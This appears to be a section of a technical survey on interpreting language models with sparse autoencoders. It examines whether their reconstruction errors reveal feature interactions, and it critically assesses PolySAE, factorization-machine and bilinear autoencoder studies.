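An interaction can fall entirely within the linear part of a dictionary's error. In the earlier AND example, $x = au + bv + ab\,w$, where $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1 and $u$, $v$ and $w$ are orthogonal unit vectors. Suppose a dictionary has perfect latents for $u$ and $v$ but none for $w$. Its error is then the interaction term, $ab\,w$. The matrix $B = ww^{\mathsf T}$ keeps only the component of $x$ along $w$, so $Bx = ab\,w$. The whole error is therefore linear in the sense of Engels, Smith and Tegmark.

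Conversely, a single linearly stored feature can produce nonlinear error. Let $x = zu$, and let the SAE's only latent have activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(z - 0.2)$. For $z$ below 0.2, the latent is inactive and the error is $zu$. Above 0.2, the error is constant at $0.2u$. The error is therefore a nonlinear function of $x$, and the nonlinearity comes entirely from the encoder.

"Nonlinear error" means error that a linear function of the activation cannot predict. It is different from a nonlinear feature and from an interaction. An interaction term $ab\,w$ may contribute to both the linearly predictable error and the nonlinear error, because a linear map can recover only some of the term if $w$ overlaps with many other active directions.

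### Four tests of the nonlinear part

Engels, Smith and Tegmark ran four tests to see whether the nonlinear part of the SAE error differs from the linear part. The first repeated the length prediction on each part, using the fact that a linear probe can predict the squared length of a sum of orthogonal features with fixed strengths. For example, if two features have strengths 2 and 3, the squared length is 4, 9 or 13 depending on which are present, and a probe that weights their directions by 2 and 3 gives the same values. Across 329 SAEs, a probe predicted the squared length of the activation almost perfectly, but did notably worse for the nonlinear error than for the linear error.

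They infer that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features. This is plausible, but features that vary in strength would also lower the score. They also see the result for whole activations as some support for the linear representation hypothesis, but an AND of two features with its own direction passes this test too. If $x = au + bv + ab\,w$, where $a$ and $b are 0 or 1 and $u$, $v$ and $w$ are orthonormal, the squared length of $x$ is $a + b + ab$, which is also the output of the linear probe $u + v + w$.

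In the second test, they took a Gemma 2 9B dictionary whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equally large and trained a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error. Its latents were also about five percentage points less interpretable, judged by how well another language model could predict their activity from a description. These differences are small, and a sparse linear dictionary would be unlikely to explain 41% of the variance in the nonlinear error if the two errors were wholly different in kind.

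The third test measured how predictions changed when one part of the error was added back to the reconstruction before running the rest of the model. Each part reduced the cross-entropy loss roughly in proportion to its size, so leaving out the nonlinear part makes predictions worse.

The last test compared the errors of small and large SAEs. Large SAEs tend to reconstruct badly the same tokens that small ones do, and the length of the small SAE's error predicts the length of the large one's well. Adding the length of the nonlinear error as a second predictor reduced the unexplained variance by up to 5%. This improvement is small, but it is consistent with the nonlinear part persisting as dictionaries grow.

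The tests give some support to treating the two parts as different. They don't identify what causes the error, because an encoder's mistakes and a stored interaction could both produce error that is hard to predict and affects the output.

### Better encoders and matching pursuit

If the encoder causes the nonlinear error, a better encoder should reduce it. Matching pursuit, the classic alternative, chooses latents one at a time. It finds the latent whose dictionary vector has the largest dot product with $x$, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the search on what remains.

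Suppose two atoms have directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the activation vector is $(1, 0)$, so only the first feature is present. An encoder that takes dot products gives latent activations of 1 and 0.6, and the reconstruction is $(1.36, 0.48)$. A bias of −0.6 on the second latent would remove the false activation, but it would also hide true activations below 0.6 and shrink larger ones. Matching pursuit selects the first atom, which reconstructs the activation vector exactly, and then stops.

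Engels, Smith and Tegmark kept the decoders of trained SAEs and replaced their encoders with gradient pursuit, a greedy search that readjusts the strengths of the latents it has already chosen as it adds new ones. With the same number of active latents, the total unexplained variance fell by 3–5%, while the nonlinear part hardly changed. This counts against the idea that a weak encoder causes most of the nonlinear error. It isn't decisive, because they didn't tune the decoder or the sparsity level for the new encoder, and a greedy search can also choose the wrong latents.

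A matching-pursuit SAE also uses the sequential search during training, so its atoms can adapt to it. Whether a latent becomes active depends on which latents were selected before it, which is a nonlinear interaction in the encoder. For example, a latent for "animal" can account for most of an activation and a latent for "dog" for the remainder. The decoder still only adds contributions, so a lower reconstruction error would be evidence that ordinary encoders are too simple, but it wouldn't show that the model stores products of features.

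Their other attempt used SAE reconstructions of earlier parts of the model. The previous layer's activation and the attention and MLP outputs that layer 20 adds to it each have their own SAE. These reconstructions predicted 4–14% of the nonlinear error at layer 20 and 6–10% of the total error. Some of the error may thus be traceable to earlier steps, but most remains unexplained. Layer 20's own reconstruction predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but this figure is hard to interpret because the nonlinear error is defined partly in terms of that reconstruction.

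A more direct approach is to fit the error with products of latents, as a factorization machine does (see "Dictionaries that multiply features together").

### SAE errors and random errors

Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, replaced activations in GPT-2 small with either the SAE's reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the original. Over 2 million tokens, reconstructions in the residual stream changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7.

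Rescaling the original activation to the reconstruction's length had almost no effect, so shrinkage did not cause the gap. The gap also remained when Gurnee changed only one token, so it wasn't due to errors adding up across the text. It varied greatly between tokens, with many reconstructions doing about as much damage as a typical random point and others doing far more.

Gurnee suggested nonlinear features as one of several explanations, along with dense features, insufficient training and an unsuitable baseline. An early respondent argued that the result might be a good sign. If later layers read activations along particular directions and are unaffected by small disturbances in the rest, then an SAE with the right directions but slightly wrong activations would do more damage than random noise. Gurnee answered that nearly every reconstruction would then be unusually harmful, which was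 not the case.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested Gurnee's baseline of random errors. Those errors were spread evenly over all directions, including many that the model hardly uses, whereas real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two real activations, or between two random vectors with the same covariance as real activations, scaled to the size of the SAE error. At layer 6, these errors changed predictions about as much as SAE errors did. At other layers the match was looser, though generally closer than with Gurnee's baseline. Most of the original gap therefore seems to come from the geometry of the activations and can be explained without interactions.

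Small disturbances to a real activation barely affect later layers, so each real activation sits on a sort of plateau. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova et al., 2024) built artificial activations by adding up SAE latents and found no such plateaus around them. The sums therefore lacked something that real activations have. It could be an interaction between latents, but it could equally be information about which latents occur together and how strongly, which the sums did not copy.

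Variance is an unreliable guide to what affects a model's behavior. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE that devoted 593 latents to the direction with the highest variance, even though changing that direction had no effect after the first token. An SAE trained to preserve the model's output used only two latents for it. They also report an experiment on concept vectors by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in which a component with only 6–7% of the variance accounted for most of the effect. Swapping this component between two concepts put the new concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest of the vector. Shi and colleagues found no independent replication of this experiment, but it illustrates how a small reconstruction error could include a component with a large effect on behavior.

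### Circles and curves

Some features need more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2025) grouped SAE latents with similar decoder directions and reconstructed activations from one group at a time. The days of the week and the months each lay in order around a circle in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, as did the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2.

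A multidimensional feature is irreducible if no rotation splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be independent, and breeds of dog might never occur together. The coordinates of a point on a circle meet neither condition, since they occur together and knowing one restricts the other. Irreducibility depends only on which values occur together, so, as with co-occurring features, it doesn't imply an interaction.

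A linear dictionary can represent a circle exactly with four latents pointing up, down, left and right, at most two of them active at a time. But the pressure for sparsity favors many latents around the circle, with only one active for each point. With 12 evenly spaced latents, the error is at most $\sin 15^\circ \approx 0.26$ of the radius. If all angles are equally common, its squared length averages 2.3% of the squared radius. The best linear map from the activation to the error explains only 2.3% of the error's variance, so almost 98% counts as nonlinear error, even though the activation contains a single feature that lies in a plane.

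The circles still matter for interactions, because of what the model computes with them. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found by intervention that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use them to add days or months, as in working out what day comes two days after Monday. Adding the angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$ requires products:

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha \cos\beta - \sin\alpha \sin\beta.$$

The model can store both angles linearly and still have to combine them nonlinearly in a later layer.

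A curved feature may need more than two dimensions. For example, Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 report that found a curved representation of the number of characters in a line of text. A linear dictionary has to approximate such a curve piece by piece. GPT-2 represents a token's position in about 20 dimensions, so Gurnee estimated that reconstructing it accurately would require 20 active latents.

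Curvature and interaction are different kinds of nonlinearity. A curve $f(t)$ cannot contain an interaction because it depends on only one quantity, and an interaction requires two. If a surface has the form $f(s, t) = g(s) + h(t)$, its interaction contrast is zero no matter how curved $g$ and $h$ are. Researchers who find a manifold with two or more coordinates can use the contrast to tell whether the coordinates interact, which the manifold's shape alone may not reveal.

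Dense features can also cause errors without curvature or interaction. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examined latents that are active on a large share of tokens. They tended to come in pairs with opposite directions, one covering the positive values along a line and the other the negative values. A new SAE trained on activations with the space spanned by these latents removed learned almost no dense latents. The density therefore seems to come from the model. This conflicts with the assumption that the model's features are sparse, but not with the assumption that they are stored linearly.

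### Codes that use magnitude

Engels, Smith and Tegmark cite a clearer exception to linear storage from outside transformers. Csordás and colleagues (2024) studied recurrent networks, which carry information along a sequence in a single state vector. On synthetic tasks, these networks learned "onion-like" features that did not fit in a linear subspace. These features encoded information in a vector's size as well as its direction.

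A simplified version shows why this is an interaction. Let the letters A and B have orthogonal directions $u_A$ and $u_B$, and let the network store the first letter of a pair at full strength and the second at a tenth of it. "AB" becomes $u_A + 0.1u_B$, and "BA" becomes $0.1u_A + u_B$. The effect of position depends on the letter, because position scales the letter's vector instead of adding a vector of its own. The contrast between letter and position is

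$$(u_A - 0.1u_A) - (u_B - 0.1u_B) = 0.9\,(u_A - u_B).$$

Two atoms still reconstruct both pairs perfectly, so the reconstruction error doesn't reveal a problem. The same two latents are active for both orders, so a researcher who ignored their strengths couldn't tell the orders apart. The evidence comes from recurrent networks on artificial tasks, so it shows that a neural network can learn such a code, but not that language models do.

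### Hierarchies and absorption

The last kind of failure can occur even when the reconstruction is perfect and every feature is linear. Suppose a model represents "animal" with direction $p$ and "dog" with an orthogonal direction $q$. Texts about dogs are also about animals, so they have the vector $p + q$. Texts about other animals have the vector $p$.

| Dictionary | Active on a cat text | Active on a dog text |
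|---|---|---|
| Atoms $p$ and $q$ | $p$ | $p$ and $q$ |
| Atoms $p$ and $p + q$ | $p$ | $p + q$ |

Both dictionaries are exact, but the second uses one latent for dogs instead of two, so training for sparsity favors it. Its first latent looks like an "animal" latent but does not activate on dogs. *A is for Absorption* introduced the term feature absorption for this behavior, because the latent for the child feature absorbs the parent feature. The paper studied hundreds of SAEs trained on language models and found that changing their size or sparsity did not seem to be enough to solve the problem.

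Evidence is mixed on whether larger dictionaries reduce absorption. In the SAEs that Peng and colleagues trained on text embeddings, an absorbed letter latent recovered in the largest dictionary. But Shi and colleagues report a benchmark of more than 200 SAEs in which increasing the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000 improved reconstruction for every design and worsened absorption for every design except the Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries so that the first latents must also reconstruct the activation on their own. A larger dictionary can therefore lower reconstruction error while making the set of latents less faithful.

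Absorption can make features look as if they interact when they don't. Suppose that the features "animal" and "dog" each independently add one unit to some logit. If the dictionary's "dog" latent has absorbed the "animal" feature, the "animal" latent doesn't fire on dog texts. Ablating it then lowers the logit by one on a cat text and by nothing on a dog text. An experimenter might wrongly conclude that being about a dog cancels the effect of being about an animal, when being about a dog only affects whether the "animal" latent fires.

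The massive activations that Delisle and Tan studied can cause a similar mistake. Where one direction dominates the variance, a TopK SAE often divides it among dozens of latents whose components in other directions cancel out. Ablating one of these latents breaks the cancellation. In four models, removing only the components in other directions from the most important latents reproduced 88–100% of the average damage from removing the latents entirely. If two latents have components $c$ and $-c$ in other directions, removing either one alone leaves an offset, but removing both does not. The way the SAE divided the dominant direction therefore makes the damage non-additive.

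### Which failures imply an interaction

| Failure | What it shows | Does it imply an interaction? |
|---|---|---|
| Error remains as dictionaries grow | The dictionary misses some of the activation | No. SAEs also leave large errors on synthetic linear features |
| Nonlinear error | A linear map of the activation cannot predict it | No. The SAE may introduce it, and an interaction can fall in the linear part |
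| SAE errors do more damage than random errors | Errors lie in directions to which the model is sensitive | No. Better baselines remove most of the gap, though not equally at every layer |
| Sums of latents lack plateaus | Artificial sums differ from real activations | Possibly. Unrealistic combinations of latents could also explain it |
| Circular features | Some features need two dimensions | Not in storage. Adding two angles needs one in the computation |
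| Curved features | Straight directions fit the feature only piece by piece | No, unless two coordinates have a nonzero contrast |
| Dense features | Sparsity is a poor assumption for part of the activation | No |
| Magnitude codes | A vector's size carries information | Yes, in the encoding, even with no reconstruction error. The evidence is from recurrent networks |
| Absorption | A latent is silent where its feature is present | No. It can create apparent interactions between latents |
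| One direction divided among many latents | Latents depend on one another to cancel errors | No. Ablation can still give non-additive results |

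## Dictionaries that multiply features together

If a model's activations contain products of features, a dictionary that multiplies latents together should reconstruct the activations better than one that only adds latents. Building such a dictionary tests for interactions more directly than searching a linear dictionary's errors for signs of them, but a fair comparison has to account for the extra parameters that product terms add. Each product is equivalent to an extra atom, so a linear dictionary with the same capacity might do just as well.

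Two designs multiply latents together. PolySAE does this inside the decoder, and a factorization machine does it to predict what an SAE has missed.

### The PolySAE decoder

Koromilas and colleagues, who presented PolySAE at the ICML conference in 2026, kept the encoder of an ordinary SAE. The decoder has three terms where an SAE has one:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + y_1 + \lambda_2\, y_2 + \lambda_3\, y_3.$$

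The term $y_1$ is linear in the latents, $y_2$ contains products of two latents, and $y_3$ contains products of three. Training sets $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$. If both are zero, PolySAE is an ordinary SAE.

To build all the pair directions from shared parts, PolySAE compresses the latent activations $z$ into a shorter list $v = U^{\mathsf T} z$, which has as many entries as the activation vector (768 in GPT-2 small). All three terms use this list:

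$$y_1 = C_1 v, \qquad y_2 = C_2\, (v_{1:R})^2, \qquad y_3 = C_3\, (v_{1:R})^3.$$

The squares and cubes apply to each entry separately, and $v_{1:R}$ is the first $R$ entries of $v$. Koromilas and colleagues set $R$ to 64 for GPT-2 small and 128 for three larger models. They also correct the columns of $U$ after every training step to keep them orthonormal (of length one and at right angles to one another), which prevents the entries of $v$ from duplicating each other.

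Squaring an entry of $v$ multiplies latents together. Suppose an entry is $0.5 z_A + 0.2 z_B$, and latents A and B have activations of 2 and 5. The entry is 1 + 1 = 2, and its square is 4. With either latent alone the square would be 1, so the interaction contrast is 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2. In general,

$$\Big(\sum_i u_i z_i\Big)^2 = \sum_i u_i^2 z_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} u_i u_j\, z_i z_j.$$

The first sum on the right contains squares of single latents, which are not interactions. They let a latent's contribution vary nonlinearly with its strength, even when no other latent is active. If a feature's direction drifts with its strength, the quadratic term could therefore improve the reconstruction without any two features interacting. The cubic term could do the same, because it contains $z_i^3$. Koromilas and colleagues report no version of PolySAE without these squares and cubes.

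The products add few parameters. An SAE for GPT-2 small with 16,384 latents has about 25.2 million parameters, and PolySAE adds $d^2 + 2dR + 2$, where $d$ is the number of entries in the activation vector. That is about 688,000, or 2.7% more. Most of them (590,000) belong to $C_1$, which splits the linear decoder into two factors but doesn't let it represent anything new. Only about 98,000 are specific to the quadratic and cubic terms. PolySAE took 20% longer to train.

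This compact design limits what the products can represent. In GPT-2 small, all 134 million pair directions lie in the 64-dimensional space spanned by the columns of $C_2$. Every latent also reaches the decoder through $v$. The matrix $C_1$ is square in all four models, so if it is invertible, $v = C_1^{-1} y_1$. PolySAE is then a linear dictionary followed by a fixed nonlinear function of the linear sum $y_1$, so two sets of active latents with the same sum always get the same quadratic and cubic terms.

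As in Smolensky's tensor products, the direction for a new pair follows from the directions of its parts. This suits regular composition better than idioms, because an idiom's meaning doesn't follow from a general rule applied to its words. Koromilas and colleagues nevertheless give "kick the bucket" as a motivating example.

### Twelve comparisons with standard SAEs

Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with standard SAEs on four models, using three sparsity rules for each (TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka). BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so the number of active latents can vary between tokens. Each dictionary had 16,384 latents and a sparsity level of 64, and was trained on 300 or 500 million tokens.

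They also measured how well single latents matched known categories, using six text-classification datasets on subjects such as people's occupations, product reviews and programming languages. For each category, they chose the latent whose average activation differed most between texts inside and outside the category, and trained a classifier on that latent alone. The classifier's F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of texts it assigns to the category that belong there) and recall (the share of the category's texts that it finds).

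The table gives the SAE's result first and PolySAE's second. The scores for five latents are the scores for one latent plus the reported gains.

| Model and sparsity rule | Mean squared error | F1 with one latent | F1 with five latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, TopK | 0.52 → 0.55 | 67.1 → 77.9 | 82.3 → 84.7 |
| GPT-2 small, BatchTopK | 0.53 → 0.54 | 65.7 → 78.0 | 79.3 → 84.5 |
| GPT-2 small, Matryoshka | 0.60 → 0.58 | 65.7 → 77.7 | 79.9 → 84.5 |
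| Pythia-410M, TopK | 0.03 → 0.04 | 71.2 → 77.0 | 81.4 → 86.8 |
| Pythia-410M, BatchTopK | 0.03 → 0.04 | 65.0 → 77.3 | 77.1 → 88.5 |
| Pythia-410M, Matryoshka | 0.04 → 0.04 | 64.2 → 74.6 | 74.9 → 85.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B, TopK | 0.23 → 0.23 | 75.9 → 81.9 | 86.1 → 88.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B, BatchTopK | 0.22 → 0.23 | 64.6 → 76.4 | 74.3 → 87.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B, Matryoshka | 0.24 → 0.23 | 64.4 → 72.1 | 75.5 → 86.4 |
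| Gemma 2 2B, TopK | 1.59 → 1.65 | 67.7 → 68.4 | 84.6 → 77.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 1.58 → 1.68 | 64.8 → 69.4 | 77.4 → 82.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka | 1.69 → 1.64 | 60.9 → 65.6 | 72.1 → 75.3 |

PolySAE had a higher reconstruction error in seven comparisons, the same error in two and a lower error in three, all three with Matryoshka SAEs. The differences were small, and the share of cross-entropy recovered never differed by more than 0.003. PolySAE can reproduce any SAE exactly by setting $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ to zero, so where it did worse, training must have found a worse solution than one that was available. Better training might make the product terms useful for reconstruction, but these results provide no evidence that ordinary SAEs reconstruct much worse without them.

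The F1 scores, by contrast, rose in all twelve comparisons, by 8.3 percentage points on average, which is the "8%" that Koromilas and colleagues report. The smallest gain was 0.7 points, for the TopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the largest of the models. With five latents instead of one, the average lead shrank to 5.5 points, and for that same SAE it became a 7-point deficit. So a few other latents in a standard SAE contained some of the information missing from its best one.

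The classifiers take only the latents' activations as input, not their products, so a higher F1 score shows that training with the new decoder produced different latents. Koromilas and colleagues suggest that the product terms absorb variation due to context, which lets each latent stay closer to a single concept. But PolySAE also changes how the linear part of the decoder trains, because it splits that part into two factors and keeps one orthonormal. In an ablation on GPT-2 small, orthonormality alone raised the F1 score from 75.0 to 77.9. The other 7.9 points of the gain over the standard SAE could come from the products or from the factorized linear part. Testing a decoder with the same linear part and no products would separate these two effects, but the ablation doesn't include one.

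Koromilas and colleagues also used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far apart a latent's activations were for texts inside and outside a category. PolySAE separated the two groups 2 to 10 times as widely. But this distance doubles if every activation doubles, so unless the latents of both dictionaries have the same scale, a large ratio may only mean that PolySAE's activations are larger.

### What the learned pairs represent

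Koromilas and colleagues also examined the products, since better latents would not show that the products represent combinations of features. They found almost no correlation between interaction strength and co-occurrence (0.06, as covered earlier). They also looked for passages where two strongly interacting latents were active on the same token. Many of the pairs fit the text well. A latent for surgery and one for transgender topics were both active on "surgery" in "gender reassignment surgery", and latents for "business" and "man" were both active in "businessman". Other pairs seem to depend on spelling, such as "field" and "university" in "Fairfield University".

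To go beyond selected examples, Koromilas and colleagues took the 10,000 latents with the most total activation, which form about 50 million pairs. About 292,000 of these pairs had a non-negligible interaction strength, and they had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rate 70,000 of them. For each pair, the model received the tokens that most activate each latent and passages in which both were active. It then scored, from 0 to 1, how strongly the passages matched the composite concept that the two latents imply. It rated 8,550 pairs, or 12%, above 0.9. The researchers conclude that PolySAE adds at least 8,550 compositional concepts to its linear dictionary.

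The ratings don't support that conclusion. If latents for surgery and for transgender topics are both active in a passage, the passage is probably about transgender surgery, whatever the decoder does with their product. The prompt didn't describe the pair's direction or its effect on the reconstruction. Interpreting the 12% would require the same ratings for pairs with a negligible interaction strength, or for pairs of latents from a standard SAE, and Koromilas and colleagues report neither.

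### Steering with the sum of two directions

Their steering experiment comes closer to testing whether the model uses the pairs. They selected 27 combinations from their examples, such as "Canada" and "oil" with the Keystone pipeline as the target. For each, they wrote 12 prompts in which the target word could plausibly come next, giving 324 prompt-concept pairs. They then added a multiple of $d_i + d_j$, the sum of the two latents' decoder directions, to GPT-2 small's activations at layer 8 and recorded how highly the model ranked the target word.

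PolySAE's directions improved the target's rank in 230 of the 324 cases and worsened it in 3. Averaged over prompts, they did better than no steering for all 27 concepts and better than a standard SAE's directions for 21. For the prompt about a controversial cross-border pipeline, GPT-2 continued with the Trans-Pacific Partnership without steering, the Trans Mountain pipeline with the SAE's directions, and Keystone XL with PolySAE's.

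The experiment tests the quadratic term only indirectly, because it does not use the pair's own direction, $d_{ij}$. It uses $d_i$ and $d_j$, which are first-order directions of the kind a standard SAE also has. The results suggest that training with the new decoder improved these first-order directions, and another comparison supports this. For each concept, Koromilas and colleagues took the difference between GPT-2's average activations on 20 sentences with the concept and 20 without it. The cosine similarity of $d_i + d_j$ with this difference averaged 0.37 for PolySAE and 0.31 for the SAE, though the two tied on 14 of the 27 concepts.

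The edit only adds the two directions, so if together they produce a meaning that neither produces alone, GPT-2's later layers must combine them. Showing that they produce such a meaning would require steering with each direction separately as well, and Koromilas and colleagues don't report those runs. For example, GPT-2 writes "gender identity surgery" when steered with the "surgery" and "transgender" directions together, but the "transgender" direction may be enough by itself.

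The comparison with the SAE also has problems. PolySAE had an advantage because the concepts came from examples it had handled well. In several of the published examples, the SAE's directions left GPT-2's continuation unchanged word for word, which could also happen if the steering was too weak. Koromilas and colleagues don't give the lengths of the two sums, so differences in steering strength may explain part of the gap. Some of the listed successes are also hard to connect to the features that were combined. For example, steering with "shooting" and "focused" toward the target "product" changed the launch of a new iPhone 6 into the launch of a new Galaxy S8.

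### Predicting the SAE's error

Claflin (2025), in the preprint *Feature Integration Spaces*, left the SAE's decoder linear and gave the multiplication to a separate module. Claflin (2026), a revised version with the same title, appeared at the AAAI conference. The original pipeline has three stages:

1. Train a TopK SAE with 50,000 latents on layer 16 of OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters.
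2. Train a neural factorization machine to predict the SAE's reconstruction error from its latents.
3. Train a second SAE on the machine's internal vectors, in order to find units that one can interpret and clamp.

Factorization machines come from recommender systems, where they estimate how pairs of attributes jointly affect a rating. Claflin's has a linear part, $\sum_i w_i z_i + b$, and a nonlinear part. In the nonlinear part, each latent has a learned vector $e_i$ of 300 numbers, and the machine adds up the products of all pairs. With 1,024 active latents there are about 524,000 pairs, but a shortcut avoids computing them one by one:

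$$\sum_{i<j} (e_i z_i)(e_j z_j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\Big(\sum_i e_i z_i\Big)^2 - \sum_i (e_i z_i)^2\Big].$$

All products and squares are computed entry by entry. For two latents whose entries are 2 and 3, the right-hand side is (25 − 13)/2 = 6, which is the product of 2 and 3. A small network with a ReLU then converts the 300 sums into a prediction of the error vector. This network means the output can also depend on combinations of three or more latents, and Claflin acknowledges that the design doesn't distinguish these from pairwise interactions.

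Both versions of the paper print the formula without the outer bracket, as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\sum_i e_i z_i)^2 - \sum_i (e_i z_i)^2$. For the values 2 and 3, this gives 12.5 − 13 = −0.5, whereas the standard formula gives 6. For a single latent with value 2, the printed formula gives 2 − 4 = −2 instead of 0. The missing bracket may only be a misprint, but if the code follows the printed formula, the nonlinear part contains squares of single latents, as PolySAE does, so one can't attribute its effect to interactions alone.

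With the SAE fixed, the factorization machine reduced the reconstruction error on held-out data by 23.4%, from 0.367 to 0.281. Claflin attributes 95.5% of the correction to the linear part and 4.5% to the nonlinear part.

The linear part cannot represent an interaction. It adds a vector $w_i$ for each latent to the SAE's own direction $d_i$, and

$$\sum_i z_i d_i + \sum_i z_i w_i = \sum_i z_i\,(d_i + w_i).$$

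An SAE with adjusted decoder directions would therefore give the same result. Such an adjustment was likely to help because the SAE in this comparison used only its 250 most active latents, and the directions that worked best with all the latents may not be the best for those 250. Claflin reports an error of 0.136 for the SAE as originally trained. If the figures are on the same scale, cutting the SAE to 250 latents added 0.231 to its error, and the factorization machine removed 0.086 of that increase.

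### Training both parts together

Claflin then trained the SAE and the factorization machine together. The joint model has 1,024 latents active at a time and sums the outputs of the SAE decoder, the linear part and the nonlinear part. Training minimizes the error of this sum. The joint model's error was 0.162, compared with 0.275 for the SAE, which Claflin reports as a 41.3% reduction.

Claflin added the linear part, the nonlinear part or both to the SAE's output, then measured KL divergence to see how each part affected the language model's predictions. The table shows the improvement over the SAE alone.

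| Parts added to the SAE | KL divergence, sequential training | KL divergence, joint training | Cross-entropy, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 29.8% | 50.9% | 25.7% |
| Nonlinear | 0.9% | 8.6% | 4.2% |
| Both | 29.8% | 51.9% | 26.2% |

In the joint model, adding the nonlinear part to the linear one improves KL divergence by one more percentage point. The interaction contrast between the two parts is 51.9 − 50.9 − 8.6 = −7.6 points, so nearly all of the 8.6-point benefit of the nonlinear part alone duplicates what the linear part provides. The remaining one-point improvement may not require multiplying features. Removing a component without retraining the others can make it look necessary, because the others were trained with it present. An SAE and a linear part trained without the nonlinear part might achieve the same improvement.

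Claflin presents the same numbers more favorably in the abstract, writing that small nonlinear components "achieve 16.5% standalone improvements". This figure is 8.6 divided by 51.9, which describes the nonlinear part alone and ignores the overlap. In the limitations section of the 2026 version, but not in the 2025 preprint, Claflin concedes that the linear gains largely overlap the nonlinear ones and that most feature computation may therefore be of lower order.

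Both versions also emphasize that the nonlinear part is small, at 3% of the parameters. They give its size as 1.1 million parameters, but 3% of the joint model's 496 million is about 15 million. The module is small by either figure, but its efficiency is hard to judge because a linear module supplies most of the same improvement.

### Was the SAE a fair baseline?

The 41.3% reduction doesn't show that the SAE missed structure, because the joint model had more parameters. The factorization machine accounts for 32.3% of the joint model's total. An SAE of equal size would have about 74,000 latents instead of 50,000, and Claflin doesn't report results for one.

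The number of active latents is also a problem. In the sequential experiment, the baseline was an SAE restricted to 250 latents. For the joint experiment, Claflin gives a limit of 1,024 for the joint model but none for the baseline. It's also unclear whether the baseline error of 0.275 belongs to a separately trained SAE or to the SAE portion of the joint model, which never had to reconstruct activations by itself. The first SAE's error of 0.136 is lower than the joint model's 0.162, and neither version of the paper explains why. If these errors are on the same scale, an ordinary SAE had already done better than the joint model.

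The linear part doesn't let the decoder represent anything new, but a second linear path may speed up learning without changing what a fully trained SAE could achieve. That may explain some of the linear part's apparent benefit, since the joint model trained on only 5 million tokens, about 1% of what Koromilas and colleagues used for most of their dictionaries. Training both models for longer would show whether the difference persists.

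### Dual encoding or a better linear fit

Claflin interprets the results as evidence for a dual encoding hypothesis, in which a network's activations encode both which concepts are present (feature identity) and how they combine (feature integration). For example, "surprise" suggests joy together with "birthday" but anxiety together with "diagnosis". On this view, a neuron that responds to both "late" and "party" may be computing something about their relationship, such as being fashionably late. Under the superposition hypothesis, the two features would instead be sharing the neuron for lack of space.

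Claflin concludes that the network naturally separates identity from integration when the architecture allows it, partly because the latents of the joint model fell into two groups. The squared lengths of their SAE weight vectors clustered around 0.05 and 0.37, whereas those of a standard SAE formed a single cluster around 0.4. Latents with short vectors had a larger share of their weights in the factorization machine (83%, compared with 71% for the others).

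A simpler explanation is that a latent with a short vector in the SAE may have most of its direction in another part of the model. The joint model has two linear paths from each latent to the output, and only the sum of their directions affects the reconstruction, so training can put any share of a latent's direction in either path. Claflin also reports a correlation of −0.987 between a latent's squared length and its share of weights in the factorization machine. But the shares in the SAE and the machine add up to 100%, so a latent with small SAE weights will have a large share in the machine almost by definition.

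Training a model with both linear paths but no nonlinear part would test the simpler explanation. If its latents also fall into two groups, the grouping does not come from feature integration. The dual encoding hypothesis would gain support if the nonlinear part still reduced the error relative to an SAE of equal size, sparsity and training. Claflin's other main argument is based on an intervention on one unit of the nonlinear part (see "The formality and emotion experiment").

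The simpler reading explains most of the measured improvement but doesn't rule out a small nonlinear component. It also leaves open how a model handles the "surprise" example. The model could represent "surprise diagnosis" with an ordinary linear atom, or compute its emotional meaning in a later layer.

### Bilinear autoencoders

Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, multiply at the other end, in the encoder. Each latent takes two weighted sums of the activation vector and multiplies them:

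$$z_i = (l_i \cdot x)(r_i \cdot x).$$

The decoder then reconstructs $xx^{\mathsf T}$, the table of all products of two entries of $x$, instead of $x$ itself. For the vector (1, 2), this table contains 1, 2, 2 and 4. An activation vector with 1,024 entries has about a million products, but Dooms and Gauderis use an algebraic shortcut to compute the error without listing them. The table is the same for $x$ and $-x$, so the autoencoder cannot distinguish a vector from its negative.

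Products of entries are different from interactions between features. If a model stores two features as a plain sum, $x = a u + b v$, then

$$xx^{\mathsf T} = a^2 uu^{\mathsf T} + ab\,(uv^{\mathsf T} + vu^{\mathsf T}) + b^2 vv^{\mathsf T}.$$

The features are stored in a purely linear way, and the product $ab$ appears only because the vector is squared. A good reconstruction of the table is therefore not evidence that features interact in the activation itself.

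The method is more useful for finding features that occupy several dimensions. Dooms and Gauderis trained it on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and inspected about 50 candidate groups of latents. Most concepts looked linear, but roughly half of the candidates also showed some nonlinear structure. In one, the first digits of years formed a circle away from the origin. Dooms and Gauderis judged these shapes by eye, and a single feature can be curved without interacting with others.

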